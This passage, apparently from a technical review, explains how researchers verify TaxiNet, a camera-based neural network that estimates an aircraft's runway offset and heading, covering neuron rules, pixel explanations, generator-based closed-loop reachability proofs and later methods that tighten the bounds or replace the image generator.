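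The few failures may not be mistakes. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that a large enough change to the inputs can turn a collision into a near miss, in which case the network is right to change its answer. When they varied one input at a time, the other vehicle's speed caused the most failures. This fits their explanation, because a slower vehicle might never reach the aircraft's path.

### Rules about neurons

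Prophecy, a tool developed at NASA Ames, groups images by how the network processes them. It produces rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the estimate is within this bound". Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe how the tool finds them:

1. Run the network on a large set of images and record which neurons in one layer are on (above zero) or off.
2. Label each image by whether the network's output meets the chosen bound.
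3. Train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about single neurons, to predict the label.
4. Turn each path through the tree into a rule if all the images at its end have the same label.

Kadron and colleagues applied Prophecy to Boeing's 24-layer network, using 13,885 images with known positions. One resulting rule is that if five particular neurons in a layer of 100 are all off, the estimated cross-track error is within 1 m of the true value. This rule covers 1,792 of the images, or about 13%.

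The rule holds for all 1,792 images because the tool discards any path with mixed results, so its performance on new images is more informative. On a separate set of 2,777 images, Kadron and colleagues report very good precision for the rules that predict correct estimates, meaning that the estimate was nearly always within the bound when the neurons matched. For rules that predict errors, precision was above 70%. These are test results rather than proofs, because Marabou could not handle this network's layers and activation functions.

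The rules also helped the team find which parts of an image influenced the network. When the example rule applied, the pixels that most influenced the rule's neurons lay between the aircraft's nose and the centerline, where a person would look to judge the offset. In one scene with a wrong estimate, a blue line on the ground seemed to interfere. In another, no part of the image stood out, so the image may have given the network no useful information.

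The team used TinyTaxiNet for formal proofs. They took runs of consecutive images that matched the same rule and let each pixel vary between its darkest and brightest value in the run. This set can be much larger than a neighbourhood of one image, but it includes unlabelled images, which have no true position to compare the estimate with. The team therefore could not prove that the estimates were accurate, only that they stayed within fixed limits, such as 10 m either side of the centerline.

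They obtained this proof for 33 of 111 runs of at least five images, and the longest run they could prove had 17 images. When they chose runs at random instead of by a rule, they could prove none. In a smaller set of images, Marabou found counterexamples for 19 of 58 runs.

The 10 m limit applies to the network's estimate of the aircraft's distance from the centerline, not to the actual distance. If an aircraft is 12 m from the centerline and the network estimates 4 m, the estimate is still within the limit. Kadron and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the limit a safety property and treat a counterexample as a scenario in which the aircraft leaves the runway. Boeing's larger network can never violate the limit, because its code caps the output at 10 m.

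A proved rule can cover a very small region of inputs, so the size of the region matters. If a proof fails, the current version of Prophecy tries again on a smaller region, if necessary shrinking it to a single image, for which the proof always succeeds.

A replication study, *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), tested whether similar rules can detect what is in a TaxiNet image. The rule for a shadow was right every time it applied to a test image, but it missed about 31% of the images with shadows. The rule for the position label "on", presumably an aircraft on the centerline, was right only 13.5% of the time. Some rules would make useful detectors, but each has to be tested separately. In 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues had already used rules from Prophecy to reject doubtful estimates while the aircraft is moving.

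### Which pixels the estimate depends on

In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) define an explanation as a set of pixels with a guarantee. As long as these pixels keep their values, the others can all change by up to δ without moving the estimate by more than τ.

The program goes through the image pixel by pixel, starting with those that seem to matter least. For each one, it uses Marabou to check whether the estimate stays within the tolerance when that pixel and all those already released vary together. If so, the program releases the pixel. Otherwise the pixel becomes part of the explanation. The order affects the result, so an image can have several valid explanations.

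The researchers trained their own taxiing network on greyscale images of 27 by 54 pixels. Its offset estimates were wrong by 0.82 m on average. An explanation takes 1,458 checks, one per pixel. With δ = 0.03, the checks took about two minutes for a simple network and almost two and a half hours for a convolutional one, the type more common in image processing.

With δ = 0.05, the explanations mostly followed the centerline and the outline of a more distant line. They also included the bottom middle of the image, even where it showed only bare pavement. Wu, Wu and Barrett interpret this to mean that the network also uses the absence of a centerline there as evidence. This seems reasonable, since bare pavement in that spot gives information about the aircraft's position.

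Their result does not support their further suggestion that a modest change, such as a difference in brightness due to the weather, would not compromise taxiing. The guarantee requires the centerline pixels to stay unchanged, but a change in the weather affects the whole image. If Marabou completes every check, a non-empty explanation even proves that the network is not robust when all pixels may vary, because otherwise the program would have released every pixel.

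Researchers still use the taxiing task to test newer explanation methods. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts from a simplified network and refines it when necessary, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for parts of a network that provably account for its behaviour. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) uses the task to show that its method also works for networks that output numbers instead of categories.

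### From the network to the aircraft

If a solver proved TaxiNet robust at each of a thousand test images, the proof would cover only the neighbourhoods of those images, and almost every image the aircraft encounters would be outside them. At 5 m/s, the painted dashes shift between one image and the next, which can turn a pixel from asphalt grey to white.

A robust network can also be consistently wrong, because local robustness compares its estimates with each other and not with the aircraft's true position. A network that returned zero offset and zero heading for every image would pass every robustness check but never steer the aircraft. A more realistic example is the painted marking that led the aircraft off the runway in Chakraborty and Bansal's study. If the network was robust on those images, it would have made the same mistake under slightly different light.

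Conversely, a network can fail a robustness check without endangering the aircraft. Chakraborty and colleagues make the general point that an error in perception may not matter to a stationary robot but could be disastrous for a fast drone. For TaxiNet, the equations of motion and steering law of Katz and colleagues show how much depends on how long an error lasts. Take an aircraft on the centerline, pointing straight ahead, with one new image per second:

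| Error in the estimated offset | Furthest the aircraft strays from the centerline |
|---|---|
| 3 m, in one image only | about 0.35 m |
| 9 m, in one image only | about 1 m |
| 3 m, in every image | about 3 m, where it stays |

If one estimate is wrong by 9 m, the aircraft stays within Boeing's 1.5 m limit because the correct estimates that follow bring it back. A constant 3 m error puts it at twice the limit. A tolerance applied to each image separately cannot distinguish these cases. Small disturbances to the images can also be harmful if they continue. In *GUARDIAN* (2026), pixel changes of at most 0.021 drive a simulated aircraft out of its safe range, although it stays safe from most starting positions when the images are undisturbed.

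### What the proofs are good for

Even when the proofs are not useful, the counterexamples are, because each one is a specific image that the network handles badly. Kouvaros and colleagues propose adding such images to the training set. This calls for caution, because Fremont and colleagues made their network worse by training it further on a narrow batch of failures.

Checks on single images can also be part of an analysis of the whole system. Julian and colleagues used Marabou this way in their stress tests, and Katz and colleagues used a solver on TinyTaxiNet as one step in their closed-loop proof.

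The results can also influence a network's design. Kadron and colleagues recommend starting with a small, simple network that a solver can handle and adding complexity only as needed. But when they trained a simpler network on Boeing's data, they could not make it accurate enough.

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), which examines an Airbus prototype, suggests that EASA, the European aviation safety agency, may eventually require evidence of robustness for certification. The study covers three common kinds of image change instead of arbitrary changes to every pixel. These are closer to what a camera on an aircraft might record, and they are faster to check because the effect of each change grows steadily with its strength.

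## How can a proof cover everything the camera might see?

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera in their closed-loop proof with a perception surrogate, a second neural network that generates a runway image for any offset and heading.

With this surrogate, the team obtained the first closed-loop guarantees for TinyTaxiNet. One guarantee is that, from any starting position within 10 m of the centerline and any heading within 10 degrees of it, the modelled aircraft settles into a region around the centerline within 16 seconds and stays there. The guarantee's value depends on how closely the surrogate's images match what a camera would record.

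### Training a network to draw the runway

The team started with 10,000 images from X-Plane, each labelled with its true cross-track error and heading error. All the images came from a 200 m stretch of runway, in the same weather and at the same time of day. The surrogate generates images in TinyTaxiNet's input format, an 8 by 16 grid of grey pixels, so it has to produce only 128 brightness values.

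The surrogate is one half of a conditional generative adversarial network, or cGAN, a pair of networks that train against each other:

1. The generator receives p, θ and two random numbers, and returns an image.
2. The discriminator receives an image together with p and θ, and estimates whether the image came from the simulator or from the generator.
3. Training adjusts the discriminator so that it makes fewer mistakes, and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more.

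If this works, the discriminator can no longer tell the two kinds of image apart. The word "conditional" refers to p and θ. Without them, the generator could fool the discriminator with a realistic image of the runway seen from the wrong place.

The two random numbers, called latent variables, let the generator draw different images for the same state, such as one with a painted dash and one with a gap.

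Nobody decides in advance what each latent variable controls. Training settles that, and the result may be a mixture of several effects. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, point out the cost: a range of latent values corresponds to no clear range of physical conditions. A guarantee for all latent values between two limits therefore can't be restated as a guarantee for, say, all positions of the dashes. (They propose a newer surrogate whose latent variables are physical quantities.)

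The first generator was a deep convolutional network, which is hard for a verification program to analyse, so the team trained a smaller network, made only of fully connected layers, to copy it. Cai, Fan and Bak, who later rebuilt the analysis, describe this replacement in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) as one of the simplifications that made the proof feasible.

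The small network learns to copy the large generator through ordinary supervised training, in which the correct output for each set of four inputs is the image the large generator produces. A small network could also train directly against a discriminator. Katz (2023), in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, the slides of her thesis defence, shows sample images from small networks trained each way next to images from the large one.

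Some images had visible artefacts when the latent variables took extreme values, so the team restricted both variables to the range from −0.8 to 0.8. The remaining images were more realistic, but the guarantee became narrower. If the original range had been −1 to 1, for instance, the restricted square would contain 64% of the original one, and the restriction would exclude any realistic images in the other 36% along with the flawed ones.

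### Joining the generator to TinyTaxiNet

The generator's 128 outputs serve as TinyTaxiNet's inputs, so the two networks can run as one. The steering law only multiplies TinyTaxiNet's two estimates by constants and adds them. The combined system therefore takes four numbers (p, θ and the two latent variables) and returns one steering angle. The image becomes a set of intermediate values inside the joined network.

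With only four inputs, a program can divide up the range of possible inputs. Joining the networks also means the proof only has to cover images the generator can produce. As the four inputs vary, these images form a thin four-dimensional sheet in the 128-dimensional space of all possible images. The proof can ignore images outside this sheet, such as random static.

In the version that Cai and colleagues analysed, the joined network has eight fully connected layers. The early layers, which draw the image, have up to 256 units each, while TinyTaxiNet's hidden layers have 32 units in total. Most of the verification work therefore goes into the artificial camera rather than TinyTaxiNet.

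Tool developers still use the joined network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark in which solvers check whether the network's output stays within a margin of a simple linear approximation.

### Bounding the steering angle

Katz and colleagues divided the possible states, from −11 to 11 m and from −30 to 30 degrees, into a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each spanning about 0.17 m and 0.47 degrees. For every cell, they needed the lowest and highest steering angle that the joined network can return for any state in the cell and any permitted latent values, which makes 32,768 bounds in total.

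The researchers computed a bound with DeepZ, which pushes a whole set of inputs through a network, layer by layer. The sets are zonotopes, which generalise boxes to slanted shapes with parallel opposite sides. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre value plus multiples of unknowns that the quantities share and that lie between −1 and 1. For example, the quantity 2 + 0.5a − 0.3b must lie between 1.2 and 2.8.

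Sharing the unknowns matters because quantities in a network depend on each other. If two units both return 2 + 0.5a, their difference is zero. A program that stored only each unit's range, 1.5 to 2.5, would have to allow for any difference from -1 to 1. Over several layers, this extra width would make the bounds useless.

Additions and multiplications by constants leave a zonotope exact, but a ReLU may not. Suppose a ReLU's input x can be anything from −1 to 3. The ReLU's graph bends at zero, which a zonotope can't represent exactly, so DeepZ encloses the graph in a straight slanted band between the lines 0.75x and 0.75x + 0.75. The band contains every true output, but also values that the ReLU can't produce for a given input.

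If the program splits the inputs at zero, the problem disappears. Between −1 and 0 the output is exactly zero, and between 0 and 3 it is exactly x. Smaller input sets leave fewer ReLUs that can switch, and therefore give tighter bounds. Strong, Katz and colleagues (2021), in *ZoPE*, exploit this with a branch-and-bound search, which finds the lowest steering angle for a cell as follows:

1. Push the whole box of inputs through the network as a zonotope. This gives a lower limit that no steering angle from the box can go below.
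2. Run the network once at the center of the box. The result is a steering angle that really occurs, so the true minimum cannot be higher.
3. If the two numbers are close enough, stop and use the lower limit.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in half along its longest side, repeat the first two steps for each half, and continue with whichever box has the lowest limit.

To find the lowest steering angle, the program can discard any box whose lower limit is above an angle it has already found elsewhere. It finds the highest angle by reversing the comparison. The method is fast for a network with four inputs, but Strong and colleagues expect it to scale poorly to networks with many inputs, because the number of boxes grows too quickly. On a set of problems from the taxiing study, their program was 85 times faster than a standard optimisation method.

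### From one cell to its successors

The next step is to compute where an aircraft in a given cell can be one second later. The controller sets a new steering angle once per second, and the equations of motion advance in 0.05-second increments between updates.

One cell covers offsets from 4.98 to 5.16 m and headings from 0 to 0.47 degrees. With perfect estimates, the steering law would give angles between about −4.0 and −3.7 degrees. The generator produces many images for these states and TinyTaxiNet makes errors on them, so the range for the joined network is wider. Suppose, for illustration, that the search returns −4.6 to −3.2 degrees.

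| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Offset at the start | 4.98 m | 5.16 m |
| Heading at the start | 0° | 0.47° |
| Steering angle (assumed) | −4.6° | −3.2° |
| Heading one second later | −4.61° | −2.73° |
| Offset one second later | 4.79 m | 5.06 m |

These ranges again combine extremes that may never occur together, but they contain every real outcome.

The new headings fall in five rows of the grid and the new offsets in three columns, so the cell has 15 successor cells. In one example, Cai and colleagues applied the original method to a cell they chose and found 18 successor cells.

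Much of this set comes from rounding. The rectangle of possible outcomes in the table has an area of about 6.3 cells, but it touches 15, and the method has to count all 15 in full. In the next second, each of these cells produces its own rectangle, which the program again rounds outwards. In Cai and colleagues' example, one cell leads to 18 cells after one second and 55 after two.

This growth could make the proof fail, but the controller counteracts it. Steering towards the line brings neighbouring states closer together, and if it does so faster than the rounding spreads them out, the set stops growing. A strong controller therefore makes the proof easier as well as steering the aircraft better.

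### Searching backward and forward

Once the program has listed the successors of all 16,384 cells, it no longer uses the networks. The list is like a map of one-way streets, and both of the team's questions are about routes on it. S(c) denotes the successors of cell c.

The first question is whether the aircraft can ever leave the runway. The program works backward from failure:

U₀ = all cells that include an offset of more than 10 m

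Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ together with every cell c for which S(c) contains a cell of Uₖ

The first round adds every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway within one second, the second round adds those from which it might leave within two, and so on. The set can only grow, and the grid is finite, so eventually a round adds nothing. If the modelled aircraft starts in a cell still outside the set, no sequence of images from the generator can make it leave the runway, however long it taxis.

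The second question is whether the aircraft reaches the center. Here the program works forward from the starting cells:

R₀ = all starting cells

Rₖ₊₁ = the successors of all cells in Rₖ

If Rₖ₊₁ equals Rₖ, all later sets are the same too. The calculation has then covered unlimited time in a limited number of steps. The aircraft may still move within the final set, but it can't leave.

At each step, both searches allow every permitted value of the latent variables, regardless of the values at the step before. The proof therefore covers some image sequences that it doesn't need to, such as one showing a gap between dashes at every step for a minute, which no real centerline would produce.

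### What the proof guarantees

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway when it starts from most cells of the grid. The result was inconclusive for cells where the aircraft is near a runway edge and pointing outwards.

Many of these cells could not be safe with any network. Even with perfect estimates and the same steering law, an aircraft that points 30 degrees to the right leaves the runway if it starts more than about 7.9 m to the right of the centerline. At 10 degrees, the limit is about 9.6 m. Other cells may be inconclusive because TinyTaxiNet estimates badly there, or only because of the rounding. The calculation doesn't distinguish these cases, but a simulation can settle some of them by finding a run that fails.

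For the second question, the team started with all offsets up to 10 m and all headings up to 10 degrees. The reachable set shrank and stopped changing after 16 seconds, or 80 m of taxiing at 5 m/s.

The second guarantee, that the aircraft reaches the center, does not include the first, that it stays on the runway. An aircraft that starts 9.9 m to the right and points 10 degrees further right crosses the runway edge almost at once, even with perfect estimates. It then turns back and reaches the center with the others. An aircraft is guaranteed to do both only if it starts in a cell that passes both checks.

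Cai and colleagues repeated the original calculation to compare it with their own, tighter method. In this repeat, the set converged after 22 seconds instead of 16, possibly because the bounds or the generator differed slightly. Based on the grid's dimensions, the starting region covers 5,192 cells, of which 661 remained at the end. These cover about the same area as a rectangle extending 2.2 m to either side of the centerline and 6 degrees either way, although the real set may have a different shape.

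The result therefore proves that the aircraft gets close to the centerline, but doesn't by itself prove that the aircraft meets Boeing's limit of 1.5 m. It is still much stronger than a batch of successful simulations, because it covers every starting state in the region and every sequence of images that the generator can produce.

The proof also depends on a fine grid. When Cai and colleagues made the cells twice as wide and twice as high, the original method could no longer show that an aircraft starting within 9 m and 10 degrees stays on the runway, and it failed at the third second. The larger cells increased the rounding but did not change the networks or the aircraft, so a failed proof of this kind is weak evidence against a system.

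### Checking the generator for missing images

Katz and colleagues, in the 2022 journal version of their study, provide a measure of how well the generator covers the plausible images.

If the generator can't draw an image that the camera might record, the safety guarantee doesn't cover that image. The generator may also draw images that no camera would record. These make the proof harder, because the aircraft has to stay safe on them too, but they don't make it false.

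Generative adversarial networks are prone to omitting some of the variety in their training images. A discriminator that evaluates one image at a time cannot directly detect that the generator always produces the same one. A generator that ignored its latent variables and produced one excellent image per state could therefore seem like a good surrogate while omitting most of what the camera sees.

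The team's measure is recall. For each training image x, they look for the nearest image that the generator G can draw:

d(x) = the smallest distance between G(p, θ, z₁, z₂) and x

Recall at a given distance is the share of training images whose d(x) is at most that distance. For example, if 9,000 of the 10,000 training images had a generated image within a distance of 1, the recall at 1 would be 90%. Plotting recall against distance gives a curve that rises to 100%, and the sooner it rises, the better the generator covers the training images.

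Finding the nearest image is an optimisation problem over the generator's inputs. Trying random inputs can turn up a close image, but a closer one might exist. Strong and colleagues show that the same branch-and-bound search can solve the problem to a chosen tolerance. For each box of inputs, the program encloses all the images from that box in a zonotope and computes the smallest distance from the zonotope to x. If that distance is larger than the distance from x to an image already found, the program discards the box.

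Katz uses the curve to compare an earlier version of the generator with its replacement, over distances from 0 to 2.5. She also shows a training image beside the two versions' reproductions of it. The curve is useful for choosing between generators, but it is harder to turn into a safety argument because it doesn't show how small the distance has to be. A slightly brighter patch of asphalt may make no difference to TinyTaxiNet, while an equally large change to a few centerline pixels could move its estimate by metres.

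The search for the nearest image should also keep p and θ within about one cell of the values at which the simulator produced the training image. If the search can choose any state, it may count a match that the generator produces only for an aircraft in a different place, and the proof would never use that image for the training image's own state.

A larger limitation is that recall only measures coverage of the training images. A generator with perfect recall could still be unable to draw a wet runway if no training image showed one. Even for the conditions in the training set, the 10,000 images leave at least 6,384 of the grid's 16,384 cells empty. In those cells, the proof relies on the generator to fill in correctly between neighbouring states, which recall on the training images doesn't test. Measuring recall on a separate set of images would be a better test, but only for the conditions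 in that set.

The training images come from the flight simulator X-Plane. The small generator imitates a larger one, which imitates the simulator's images of a runway. Recall checks only how well the generator covers those images, so it leaves open how closely they match a real runway. Akinwande and colleagues note that a guarantee proved with a surrogate model carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful to it.

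### Why the aircraft can still fail

The frequent failures that Fremont and colleagues found do not contradict the safety proof for TinyTaxiNet. Their tests used Boeing's network instead, in varied light and weather and on a stretch of runway ten times as long as the one in the generator's training images. The failures that they traced to shadows and to a runway intersection occurred on kinds of images that the generator was not trained on.

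The requirements also differ. In most of their failing runs the aircraft stayed on the runway, so those runs would pass under the 10 m rule.

Julian and colleagues stress-tested TinyTaxiNet with altered images. These images are close to ones the generator can produce, but the generator almost certainly can't produce them exactly, so the proof does not cover them.

One could extend the proof to images the generator doesn't produce. Strong and colleagues describe a "noise buffer", which adds every possible small pixel change to the generator's images before they reach the second network. A wide enough buffer would also make up for small errors in the generator. If every training image lay within the buffer around some generated image, the proof would cover them all.

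The stress tests suggest that the buffer would have to be narrow. The search found image changes of 0.028 that steered the aircraft off the taxiway, so a proof with a buffer that wide would probably fail, as it should. Julian and colleagues used a different steering law, so the threshold may not be the same here. A buffer of 0.01 or 0.02 might work, but the generator would then have to match real images to within a few grey levels at every pixel. Computing the bounds would also take much longer, because each step of the optimisation would involve solving a second optimisation problem over the buffered images.

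The map by Chakraborty and Bansal seems to conflict most directly with the proof, because it shows the same network and steering law failing on the same runway. In some of the failing positions, the aircraft is close to the edge and pointing outwards, where the proof is also inconclusive.

If the calculation is correct, an aircraft that starts in a guaranteed cell can leave the runway only if it moves differently from the equations or its camera captures at least one image that the generator cannot produce. The second may explain why a painted marking led the aircraft off the runway in one study, since a generator trained on images without the marking would be unlikely to produce it. Such failures are useful for checking a surrogate because they reveal missing images that matter for safety, which recall on the training set cannot do.

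Katz and colleagues leave changes in weather and time of day to future work. The obvious way to include them is to collect more varied images and give the generator more latent variables, or wider ranges for the existing ones. With each addition, the proof must cover more images, so the steering bounds in every cell can only stay the same or get wider. Cai and colleagues say that more latent variables, wider latent ranges and sharper images would all require faster verification methods than their own.

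## What have later methods added to that proof?

The closed-loop proof for TinyTaxiNet has two weaknesses. Its reachable sets are larger than the true ones, so the proof can fail even when the aircraft is safe, and its images come from a generator that may not match the camera. Most later work either computes tighter reachable sets to prove more about the same generated images, or uses images closer to the camera's to make the proof more relevant to a real runway.

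### Linking the steering angle to the state

Cai and colleagues trace the excess size of the sets to two errors. One, the one-step error, arises within a single second because Katz and colleagues combine the extreme steering angles with the extreme headings without tracking which state led to which angle.

Take the earlier example of an aircraft with perfect estimates, 4 to 5 m to the right of the line. For small angles, one second of steering changes the heading by roughly the steering angle, so in degrees:

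θ′ ≈ θ + φ = θ − 0.74p − 0.44θ = 0.56θ − 0.74p

Bounding the simplified expression, in which θ appears only once, gives the true range of −4.8 to −1.8 degrees. Bounding θ and φ separately gave a range more than twice as wide.

TinyTaxiNet's estimates are imperfect, so no one can do this algebra by hand. Cai and colleagues instead use a method they call composition. They attach the equations of motion to the joined generator and controller, and analyse the whole second as one function from the current state to the next.

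The first attempt added the equations of motion to the network as an extra layer and passed the result to α,β-CROWN, a leading solver. This failed because the solver starts with rough bounds and tightens them later. If the rough bounds on the steering angle extend past 90 degrees, the tangent in the equations has no finite bound, even though no real steering angle comes close to that value.

Their second version uses star sets. Like a zonotope, a star set describes its points as a centre plus multiples of a few directions. It can also include inequalities that relate the multiples to each other, so it can represent a zonotope with a corner cut off. When a ReLU's input may be positive or negative, the solver nnenum splits the star at zero and continues with both pieces. Each piece is exact and still expresses the steering angle in terms of the original offset, heading and latent values, but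 the number of pieces can grow quickly in a large network.

Star sets have flat sides, so they can't exactly represent the curves of sine and tangent. The method therefore replaces each curve with a straight line and adds the largest possible gap between the two. This gap is tiny here. For steering angles between −4.6 and −3.2 degrees, the gap for the tangent adds less than a thousandth of a degree to the heading after one second, compared with the 0.47 degrees that a grid cell spans.

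In the example cell that Cai and colleagues chose, composition reduced the number of successor cells from 18 to 13.

### Rounding less often

The other error, the multi-step error, comes from rounding each outcome up to whole cells at the end of every second.

Cai and colleagues reduce this error by unrolling the loop. They chain two copies of the composed system and compute where the aircraft can be after two seconds, without rounding in between. The combined system has six inputs: the offset, the heading and two latent variables for each second. The method still needs the one-second calculation, because the two-second calculation alone would not detect an aircraft that is off the runway after one second and back on it after two.

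| | Original method, repeated | Composition | Composition with two steps unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from the example cell after two seconds | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final set | 661 | 383 | 240 |
| Time until the set stops changing | 22 s | 22 s | 26 s |

The final sets come from the same starting region as in the original proof. The repeated run converges later than the 16 seconds Katz and colleagues reported, so the fair comparison is between the columns of the table.

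The smallest final set is 64% smaller than the original one (240 versus 661). In their conclusion, Cai and colleagues report a 175% reduction, which is impossible. The original set is 175% larger than the smallest one.

All three calculations describe the same aircraft, so the longer time in the last column does not mean that the aircraft takes longer to settle. A looser calculation can stop earlier because rounding prevents its set from shrinking further.

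A rectangle extending 2.2 m and 6 degrees either way has about the same area as the original final set. If the smallest set had the same proportions as this rectangle, it would extend about 1.3 m to either side of the centerline, just inside Boeing's 1.5 m limit. But the number of cells does not determine the set's shape, and a slanted set of the same area could extend further. Proving that the set stays within the limit would require checking its outermost cells.

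Unrolling takes much more computing time than composition. For the whole grid, composition took about 51 hours, or about 11 seconds per cell, while the two-step version took 3,955 hours, or more than 14 minutes per cell. These times are only a rough guide because the work ran on several machines with different hardware. Composition alone removes 278 of the 421 cells that the two-step version removes from the final set, or about two thirds, in little more than 1% of the computing time.

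### When the original method fails

The original method could already show that the aircraft converges, so Cai and colleagues changed the task in two ways to show where tighter bounds help.

One test used the grid with cells twice as wide and twice as high, on which the original method fails at the third second. Composition alone failed at the same point, but the two-step version proved that the aircraft stays on the runway.

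Unrolling on a coarser grid probably would not save time, although Cai and colleagues present coarser grids as a way to do so. At 14 minutes per cell, the 4,096 larger cells would take almost 1,000 hours, about 19 times as long as composition takes on the fine grid. The test is better evidence that unrolling gives tight bounds than that it is practical.

The other test used a controller with less training, which corrected errors more slowly. The aircraft started up to 9.9 m to the right of the centerline, either parallel to it or pointing up to 10 degrees towards it. The original method failed at 15 seconds, while both new versions proved that the aircraft stays on the runway. This is the more useful result, because a designer who relied on the original method might have rejected a controller that was safe on all the generator's images.

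### Cameras that take images more often

TaxiNet's camera takes only one image per second, which makes the proof easier. At a heading of 4 degrees, the aircraft moves 0.35 m sideways in that second, about two cells. If the camera took 20 images per second and the analysis rounded after each one, the aircraft would move only a tenth of a cell between roundings, which is less than the rounding itself.

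Cai and colleagues had this problem with a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle and receives 20 images per second. Without unrolling, they could not prove any starting state safe, even with the car almost stationary and nearly 60 m from the obstacle. The car moved at most 1.5 cm per step, but the calculation extended the reachable set by a whole 60 cm cell each time, until the set reached the obstacle.

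Unrolling three steps left 38.7% of the cells undecided. Slowing the controller to five images per second reduced this to 3.5%, although the car braked slightly worse and crashed from a few more starting cells. A taxiing system with a faster camera would probably face the same trade-off between being easy to prove safe and performing well.

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) model the taxiing aircraft's motion as continuous instead of dividing it into fixed steps. They compute its reachable set with CORA, a program for such systems. To do this, they approximate the joined generator and controller with a set of linear formulas, plus a margin for the approximation error. A solver then has to confirm that the network's output stays within that margin of the formulas. The taxiing benchmark in *The 7th International Verification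 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* comes from this check.

### Dividing only the cells that need it

The taxiing proofs divide the whole range of states into equal cells, even where much larger ones would be enough. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) start with one large region and split only the parts that remain undecided.

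A cell can remain undecided because it contains both safe and unsafe starting states, or because the bounds are too loose. Geng and colleagues run 1,000 simulations and fit a statistical model that predicts where the boundary between safe and unsafe states lies. If the predicted boundary crosses a cell, they cut the cell to separate the two sides. Otherwise, they cut along whichever state variable most affects the controller's actions. The simulations only guide the cutting, and proving a cell safe still requires a calculation that covers all of its states.

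On a task where a cart balances a pole, this left 8.2% of the starting region undecided, compared with 21.9% when Geng and colleagues cut every cell in half along all four state variables within the same time limit. They did not try the method on taxiing, where it could help with the inconclusive cells near the runway edges. Some of those cells contain truly unsafe starting positions.

### Latent variables with a physical meaning

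Replacing the generator changes which images a proof covers, whereas tightening the bounds does not. Akinwande and colleagues replace it with what they call a stochastic world model, a network that produces an image from the state and a few physical quantities. In their colour version of the braking task, the physical quantity is the sun's angle above the horizon, from 0 to 90 degrees, so they can specify which sun positions a guarantee covers.

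The simulator records the sun's position with each image, so the network can be trained without a discriminator. The network generates an image from the recorded state and sun position, and training reduces the difference between that image and the recorded one.

The state enters at the first layer and determines the layout of the scene. The latent variables enter near the end, where they brighten, darken or rescale whole parts of the drawing process. This suits lighting, which changes how things look, but probably suits the painted centerline dashes less well, because their position changes the layout.

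Akinwande and colleagues compared the image models on taxiing using the 10,000 small images that Katz and colleagues had released. They kept 1,002 images for testing and had each model generate an image for the offset and heading of each test image. They then measured how closely each generated image matched the real one, using the typical pixel error on a scale from 0 to 1 and the structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and is 1 for identical images.

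| Image model | Adjustable numbers | Typical pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large original generator, retrained | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Small original generator | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Smallest world model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Medium world model | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Largest world model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |

The largest world model is almost the same size as the small original generator, and its pixel error is 21% lower. The smallest world model also has a lower pixel error than both generators. Using it could reduce the computation needed for proofs, because most of the computation in bounding the joined network goes into generating the image.

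The small original generator did worse despite one advantage in the comparison. It had learned from a larger network trained on all 10,000 images, including the test images.

The comparison probably favours the world models in another respect. Each model produced only one image per test image, with its latent variables set to the middle of their range. A network trained to minimise pixel errors tends to produce a compromise, such as a faint smear where a dash may or may not be. A generative adversarial network is trained to produce a realistic image, which may show a dash where the test image has a gap, and that mismatch greatly increases its pixel error. A test such as the recall measure, which searches the latent values for the closest match, would better show whether a model can produce both the dash and the gap.

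The taxiing comparison also provides little evidence about the advantage of physical latent variables, because all the taxiing images come from the same weather and time of day. No model could learn the effect of light from them. The world models draw more accurate images of those conditions but do not add new conditions.

Even the smallest typical error, 0.032, is larger than the pixel changes that steered the aircraft off the taxiway in Julian and colleagues' stress tests. The world model's errors are probably much less dangerous, because they are not chosen to do harm. But a noise buffer wide enough to cover them would probably still make the proof fail.

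Akinwande and colleagues ran their full verification procedure on the braking task only, because Cai and colleagues had already verified taxiing. The procedure settled more than 80% of the cells in the colour version and all 10,000 in the greyscale version, 38% of which Cai and colleagues had left undecided. In the greyscale version, unrolling settled only three cells, while working backward from the unsafe states accounted for more than half of the cells proved safe.

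### One image for each state

Geng and colleagues remove the latent variables by using a deterministic world model, which generates one image for each state. This makes the bounds much tighter, because the analysis no longer has to cover every latent value at every step. The tests covered a car-braking task and three standard control exercises, but not taxiing. In these tests, a generative adversarial network gave safety margins with ranges 1.9 to 69 times as wide as those from the deterministic model.

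Geng and colleagues also take the controller into account during training. They cover small patches of each image to see which ones change the controller's action, and give those pixels more weight. They also penalise the model when the controller acts differently on the model's image than on the real one.

The results show why pixel error alone is a poor measure of a surrogate. In one exercise, where a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, the deterministic model without the penalty on actions had about 1/21 of the adversarial network's squared pixel error. But its simulated path for the car was hardly more accurate, deviating from the true path by 3.05% of the range of states, compared with 3.52% for the adversarial network. With the penalty, the deviation fell to 0.07%. The taxiing world models' better pixel scores therefore do not guarantee that a simulated aircraft would follow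 a more realistic path.

When Geng and colleagues made the penalty very large, the surrogate's images became inaccurate while the controller's actions stayed accurate. The surrogate had learned to suit that one controller instead of imitating the camera, so it might no longer be valid if Boeing retrained TaxiNet.

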